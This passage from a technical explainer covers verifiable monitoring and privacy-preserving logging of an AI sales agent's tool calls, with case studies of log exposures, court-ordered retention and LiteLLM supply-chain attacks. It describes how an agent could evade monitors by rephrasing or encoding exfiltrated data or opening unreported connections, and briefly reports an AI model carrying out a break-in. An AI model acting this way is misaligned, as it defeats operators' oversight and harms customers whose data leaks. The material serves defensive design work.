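3. When the encrypted reply arrives, the agent commits to it, for example by sending the verifier a hash.
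4. The verifier then gives the agent its share of the key. The agent can now read the reply but can no longer replace it.
5. The agent shows the verifier the parts that matter, or gives a zero-knowledge proof about them.

In the dispute, the company could reveal the part of the reply that contains the call to delete_customer and keep the rest of the conversation private. The provider doesn't have to cooperate or change its servers.

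Joint computation is slow. Luo and colleagues study a simpler arrangement in which the verifier relays the connection and keeps its own copy of the ciphertext, so the agent can't later produce a different one. The verifier sees the same metadata as any eavesdropper. The agent still has to show that it is decrypting with the right key, because here too a single ciphertext can be made to decrypt to two different messages under different keys.

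These proofs suit audits of selected calls but can't show that an agent's record is complete, because the agent could open a second connection without telling the verifier. The proofs also establish only what the server sent, and an MCP server can send a false answer over an authentic connection.

### Which rules about agents these methods can check

The methods differ most in the kinds of question they can answer. For the sales agent, four questions might matter:

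| Question | BlindBox | Zero-knowledge proof | Program in an enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the request call a forbidden tool? | yes | yes, in under a second or a few seconds | yes |
| Does it contain something that looks like a passport number? | only after a keyword match unlocks the connection | yes, at 2 to 3 milliseconds per byte | yes |
| Has the agent made more than fifty lookups this hour? | yes, by counting matches on find_customer | not with Zombie, which checks each message separately | yes |
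| Does the lookup fit the agent's task? | no | only if the operator can turn the task into a fixed rule | possibly, if the program also knows the task |

Fixed rules work well on tool names because an agent can't disguise them. The server accepts delete_customer only under that exact name. Fixed rules work less well on free text, because an agent smuggling out a customer list can rephrase it, translate it or encode it in other characters, and it would no longer match a keyword or pattern.

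An operator can sometimes turn a question of judgement into a fixed rule. If a salesperson asks about ana@example.org, the software that takes the request could give the middlebox a salted hash of that address. The agent would then have to prove that the address in its lookup has the same hash. This works when the task names the customer, but not when the agent has to decide which records to open, as with "find the clients most likely to cancel".

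For such tasks, the monitor probably needs a language model to read the request and compare it with the instructions. In principle, the agent could run the model itself and prove in zero knowledge that the model approved the message. But a model with a billion parameters does roughly a billion multiplications per token it reads. The proof for the Microsoft rules on a 2,000-byte message needed about 1.2 million equations and took 6.4 seconds. At that rate, a proof for a single token would take about an hour and a half. Proof methods designed for neural networks should be much faster, but they would have to be thousands of times faster than this to keep up with an agent.

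Running the model in an enclave is more realistic, provided the hardware can attest to a program of that size. The operator's staff would see only the model's verdicts. However, a language model is much harder to audit than a short program that compares tool names. If instructions hidden in a message misled the model, the attestation would still be valid, because the approved program was running.

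Even a correct verdict may not be enough to answer later questions. If a customer asks in three months which of their records the agent opened, proofs that every request obeyed the rules won't contain the answer. The company would need a stored copy of the requests, or at least of the customer numbers in them.

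## Protecting the logs: leaks, court orders and record-keeping rules

TLS protects a message only while it crosses the network. Once a monitor has written the message to a log, anyone who can open the log can read it, even if they could not have decrypted the connection. Since January 2025, outsiders have gained access to chat logs through an open database and a series of court orders. In the same period, attackers have twice spread malware that steals the kind of credentials that protect such logs.

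### DeepSeek's open log database

In January 2025, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz examined about 30 public web addresses belonging to the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. Most looked harmless, but two hosts accepted connections on unusual ports that led to a ClickHouse database, a type companies often use for logs. The database had no password, so any visitor could query it through a web page.

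One table held over a million log entries dating from 6 January, including chats and API keys in readable form. DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported it, and Wiz published its findings on 29 January, according to Computer Weekly's *DeepSeek API, chat log exposure a 'rookie' cyber error*. The researchers deliberately ran very few queries, so they didn't report how many people's chats were in the table.

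An eavesdropper would normally have had to defeat TLS to read one of those chats, but anyone with a web browser could read them in the database. Visitors also had full control of the database, so they could have changed or deleted entries. A hash chain would have revealed such edits if DeepSeek had saved the latest hash elsewhere, but it wouldn't have kept the chats private.

### Court orders for ChatGPT's logs

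The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on its articles, and other publishers later joined. The publishers wanted to search ChatGPT's answers for copied text, but OpenAI was deleting some of them under its normal rules. According to Law360's *OpenAI*, the court refused in January 2025 to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether the company could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted.

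In May, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang went further and ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted, even where a user or a privacy law required deletion (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, Wang, 2025). District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it fair to infer that some users delete chats because they have used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

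The order also covered the API, through which agents send their prompts and tool results. OpenAI normally removes this data from its logs after 30 days (Lightcap, 2025, *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*). Customers with a zero-data-retention agreement were unaffected, because OpenAI had never stored their data. Such an agreement is good protection against a court order served on the provider, but the operator also loses the API log, which it could otherwise compare with its own records to find missing entries.

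OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) still requires it to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI must also keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to websites that the publishers named.

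The publishers also wanted to see the logs, and OpenAI says the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes these as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 that left out API and business customers. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that the court rejected OpenAI's offer to search the sample and hand over only the relevant chats. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025), Judge Wang relied on two safeguards, which were that OpenAI would remove identifying details and that a protective order covered the data.

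On 5 January 2026, Judge Stein affirmed Judge Wang's order that OpenAI produce 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations, ruling that she had adequately balanced privacy against relevance (MLex, *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets*, 2026). OpenAI complied, and says its access controls are meant to stop the Times from copying or printing chats that aren't directly relevant (*Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*). In March, Judge Wang ordered the company to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

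The publishers asked for sanctions against OpenAI in July 2026. Their motion alleges that OpenAI deleted conversation logs and hid for two years that it had tools to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers were still waiting in early November for a ruling on summary judgment, which could settle claims without a trial.

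An operator that promises to delete customers' data after 30 days may be unable to keep that promise, because a court in a lawsuit unrelated to those customers can order it to stop deleting data.

### Malware in a gateway for model traffic

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that forwards requests to models from many providers. Prompts pass through it in readable form, and it often holds the API keys for every model service a company uses.

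On 24 March 2026 attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used when building its releases. The malware collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and environment variables, and sent them to a server whose name resembled LiteLLM's. Both versions contained the malware in the file that runs the gateway. The second version also ran it whenever any Python program started.

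FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the company that first reported the attack to PyPI discovered it. An MCP plugin in the Cursor editor depended on LiteLLM and automatically fetched the new, compromised version. A bug made the malware keep starting copies of itself until the machine crashed, which drew attention to it.

LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives a duration of 2 hours and 32 minutes and a total of more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's duration is more reliable, because PyPI removed the files itself and did not receive the first report until 79 minutes after the upload. The number of victims is much less certain, since automated systems may download a package many times. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro,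 2026) reported in August that the attack may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations.

Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers, confirmed a breach (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup*). The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes of Mercor's data. Mercor did not immediately respond to questions about that claim, according to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM*.

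The malware's known targets were credentials rather than prompts. But code inside a gateway could copy every message just as easily, and a stolen database password may give access to the log. The TLS connections on both sides of the gateway would have kept working normally.

People who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image escaped the March attack because the image used exact versions of its components, but this didn't protect them in October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the October attack to May, when somebody published a configuration file containing the master key to LiteLLM's internal system for running agents. Staff removed the file but forgot to revoke the key. On 10 October an attacker used it to steal a token with full control of LiteLLM's code repositories. On 21 October the attacker published a malicious version through the official release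 process, on PyPI and as Docker images.

LiteLLM 1.107.0 also stole model providers' keys from the gateway's database, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites an estimate of 49,000 downloads and says the attacker was trying stolen cloud credentials within hours.

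PyPI recommends refusing any package younger than a set age, such as three days. This would have blocked the malicious PyPI packages in both attacks, because PyPI removed them within three hours, but it would not have stopped anyone from fetching October's Docker images. An operator who adopts this rule needs an exception for urgent security fixes.

Attackers can get into some gateways without malware. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a scan of about 3,000 LiteLLM gateways reachable from the internet. About 290 of them accepted a default master key or required no login.

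### Laws that require logs

The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen or rank job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The sales agent is probably not high-risk.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | the system's provider, usually its developer | the system can automatically record events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation |
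| 19 | the provider | keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | the deployer, the organisation using the system | keep the logs under its control for at least six months; tell workers before using the system in their workplace |

In May, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these duties. For uses such as hiring and credit, the start date would move from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts, it would move from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

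Article 12 lists specific log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result. The article does not require a copy of every message. The six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless other laws, especially those on data protection, provide otherwise.

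Some industries have stricter record-keeping rules. In the US, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep their business communications for at least three years. This is one of the duties that led banks to object to TLS 1.3. The rule probably also covers messages an agent sends to clients on a broker's behalf.

### Laws that limit monitoring and storage

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to an agent's log if the log contains information about identifiable people, such as the email address ana@example.org. The company needs a legal basis for keeping the data, may collect only what its stated purpose requires, and must delete the data when they are no longer needed for that purpose. People can ask for earlier deletion, but the company may refuse if another law requires it to keep the data or if it needs them for a legal claim.

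The log may also record what employees asked the agent to do. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company fired a sales engineer after reading his private messages on a chat account he had opened for work. The European Court of Human Rights ruled that Romania's courts had not properly protected his privacy. They should have considered whether the company had warned him about the monitoring, how much it read, what reason it had and whether a less intrusive measure would have worked. An employer that wants to log prompts should tell its staff first and consider whether logging only tool names and times would be enough.

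In the US, federal law generally prohibits intercepting electronic communications in transit but allows it if one party consents. California and some other states require everyone's consent for confidential communications. A company usually has a strong legal case for monitoring its own agent, because the agent communicates on its behalf. The case is weaker if the same proxy or kernel probe also captures an employee's private browsing.

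### Storing less

The simplest way to limit what a log can leak is to store only approved fields, so that access tokens and passwords are never written to disk. LiteLLM's gateway doesn't store messages unless an operator turns storage on, according to LiteLLM's *v1.59.0*.

A single setting rarely covers every copy of the logged data. LiteLLM's *Getting Started with UI Logs* describes an option that keeps prompts out of the gateway's own log but still sends them to other connected logging tools. An agent also shouldn't be able to turn redaction off. LiteLLM has a request header that turns it off, but the gateway ignores the header unless the operator has allowed it for that key or team.

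If the log has to show when two calls concerned the same customer, the monitor can replace the customer's email address with a keyed hash, computed from the address and a secret key. The same address always gives the same hash. An ordinary hash would be much weaker, because a thief with a list of likely addresses could hash each one and look for matches. The company must store the key away from the log. The keyed hashes are still personal data under the GDPR when the company holds them, because it can link them to people.

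Deleting log entries early also limits how much a leak can expose. When a company's agents open 2,000 customer records a day, a thief who copies the log gets 60,000 entries if the company keeps them for 30 days and 730,000 if it keeps them for a year. The company has to delete entries from its backups on the same schedule.

### Entries that the logging machine can't read back

The logging program can also encrypt each entry so that only an auditor can read it:

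1. The auditor creates a key pair on a separate machine and gives the logging program only the public key.
2. For each entry, the program picks a new random key and encrypts the entry with it.
3. The program encrypts that entry key with the auditor's public key and stores the result beside the entry.
4. It erases the entry key and the readable text.

The March malware used the same method on the data it stole. It encrypted the data with a random AES key, then encrypted that key with the attackers' RSA public key. Anyone who recorded the upload and removed the TLS encryption would still have found only ciphertext.

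RSA with small numbers shows how the method works. Suppose the auditor's public key is the pair 3 and 33, and the private key is 7. If the entry key is 4, the program computes 4^3 = 64, divides by 33 and stores the remainder, 31. The auditor computes 31^7 mod 33 and recovers 4. The logging machine never has the private key. Anyone could work out the private key in this example by factoring 33, but real RSA uses numbers with hundreds of digits. It also adds random padding.

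For the customer lookup, the stored entry might look like this (with invented values):

```
{"time": "2026-12-01T14:02:11Z", "session": "s-5521",
 "tool": "find_customer", "customer_code": "83c1f0a97d42",
 "audit_key": "2026-12", "entry_key": "b81e07...", "content": "5fa29c..."}
```

Staff can search the first four fields, for example to count how often the agent looked up one customer. The customer's address and the result are in the encrypted part.

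An intruder who takes over the logging machine at noon can read each new entry before the program encrypts it, but can't read the content of the morning's entries. The intruder can also add false entries, because anyone with the public key can encrypt them, so the operator still needs a hash chain. The operator can compute the hashes from the encrypted entries, which lets someone check the chain without being able to read the log. Any monitor that raises alerts about the content has to examine each message before encryption.

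### Splitting the auditor's key among three people

An auditor who alone holds the key to the logs could read all of them, or lose the key. Shamir's secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, can split the key among three people so that any two can recover it together but one alone cannot.

To split the private key 7 into shares, a program picks a random multiplier, here 9. Each person's share is the remainder when 7 plus 9 times their number is divided by 23. The program then erases the multiplier and the original key.

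| Key holder | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1, head of security | 7 + 9 × 1 = 16 | 16 |
| 2, company lawyer | 7 + 9 × 2 = 25 | 2 |
| 3, outside auditor | 7 + 9 × 3 = 34 | 11 |

Suppose the head of security is corrupt. Their share, 16, fits a key of 7 with the multiplier 9, but it fits a key of 10 with the multiplier 6 equally well, and every other key from 0 to 22 also has a multiplier that fits. The share therefore gives no information about the key, and the head of security can't read any encrypted content.

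The head of security could also try to block an investigation by supplying a false share. If the false share were 17, combining it with the lawyer's 2 would give the key 9, which wouldn't decrypt the entries. The lawyer and the outside auditor could then recover the right key without the head of security.

If the lawyer is corrupt too, the two can combine their shares to recover the key. They subtract one share from the other to get the multiplier, 2 − 16 = −14, which is 9 modulo 23 (−14 + 23 = 9). They then subtract the multiplier from 16 to get the key, 7. With it they can read every entry encrypted to that key, including future ones, without the outside auditor finding out.

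If one person loses their share, the other two can still recover the key. They should then create three new shares with a new multiplier and destroy the old ones. If a second share were lost before they did this, nobody could read the encrypted entries again.

If the holders recover the private key, whoever controls the machine that combines their shares can copy it and read the whole log. Threshold decryption avoids this by letting the holders open a single entry without putting the key together. For example, the program could give the first two holders 3 and 4, which add up to the private key, 7, and give every other pair its own two numbers. To open the entry whose encrypted key is 31, one holder computes 31^3 mod 33 = 25 and the other computes 31^4 mod 33 = 16. The results multiply to 400, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33, and 4 is the entry key. In a real system, the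 holders' numbers would be random and as large as the private key.

Splitting a key helps only if a thief can't steal two shares at once. In October 2026, LiteLLM's releases required two engineers, one to start the release and one to approve it. An attacker stole two engineers' tokens from the same build systems and used one for each step. Until a few days earlier, approval had required a special account locked to a device in LiteLLM's office, but the company relaxed that rule to release updates faster. Wang points out that the attacker also had the organisation owner's token and so could have removed the rule anyway.

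A company can also use split keys for deletion. If it creates a new key pair every month, it can make an old month's content unreadable, even in forgotten backups, by destroying that month's key shares. At least two of the three holders must destroy their shares, because any two shares are enough to recover the key.

### When redaction and deletion remove the evidence

Deleting or redacting logs can hinder investigations, because investigators often don't know in advance what they will need. In August 2026, Anthropic discovered a break-in that one of its models had carried out in January. Deleting the transcripts after 30 days, or even after the AI Act's six-month minimum, would have destroyed the evidence. Similarly, if a hidden instruction told an agent to send data to a certain email address, a filter that redacts email addresses would delete the best clue.

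The New York Times case includes such a dispute. OpenAI says it processed the chats to remove or mask private information, while the publishers say the processing made the data they received unfit for analysis (Darth Sahara, 2026, *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик*).

Keeping two versions of the log resolves much of the objection to redaction. Staff use the redacted version for daily work, and the key holders decrypt the full entries only for an investigation. Both versions can leave out passwords and access tokens, because a keyed hash is enough to show which token somebody used. However, the encrypted version is still a copy of customers' data. A court can order the key holders to decrypt it, and the GDPR's storage limits apply to it.

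Deletion is harder to defend, because nobody can recover an entry once every copy or key is gone. A company can reduce the loss by keeping a whole session longer whenever a monitor flags anything in it. Even a weak monitor might be good enough for this, because it only has to flag a session once. The monitor that flagged only about 1% of Claude Mythos 5's actions would still have caused that run to be kept longer. But a session with no flags would be deleted on schedule.

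The company also needs a way to stop deleting logs for particular accounts or sessions. US federal courts can penalise a party that fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic evidence once it should expect a lawsuit, and the penalties are harshest if the party meant to deprive the other side of it. A company that stores everything in one log with one deletion date may have to keep every customer's data because of a dispute with one customer.

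For the sales agent, a sensible compromise might be to keep the encrypted content for a year and the tool names and times for longer. A year would have covered the gap between January and August, but the company would have to justify it under the GDPR. If it can't, it should delete the content sooner and accept that an investigator may later learn that the agent called find_customer at 14:02 but not which address it looked up.
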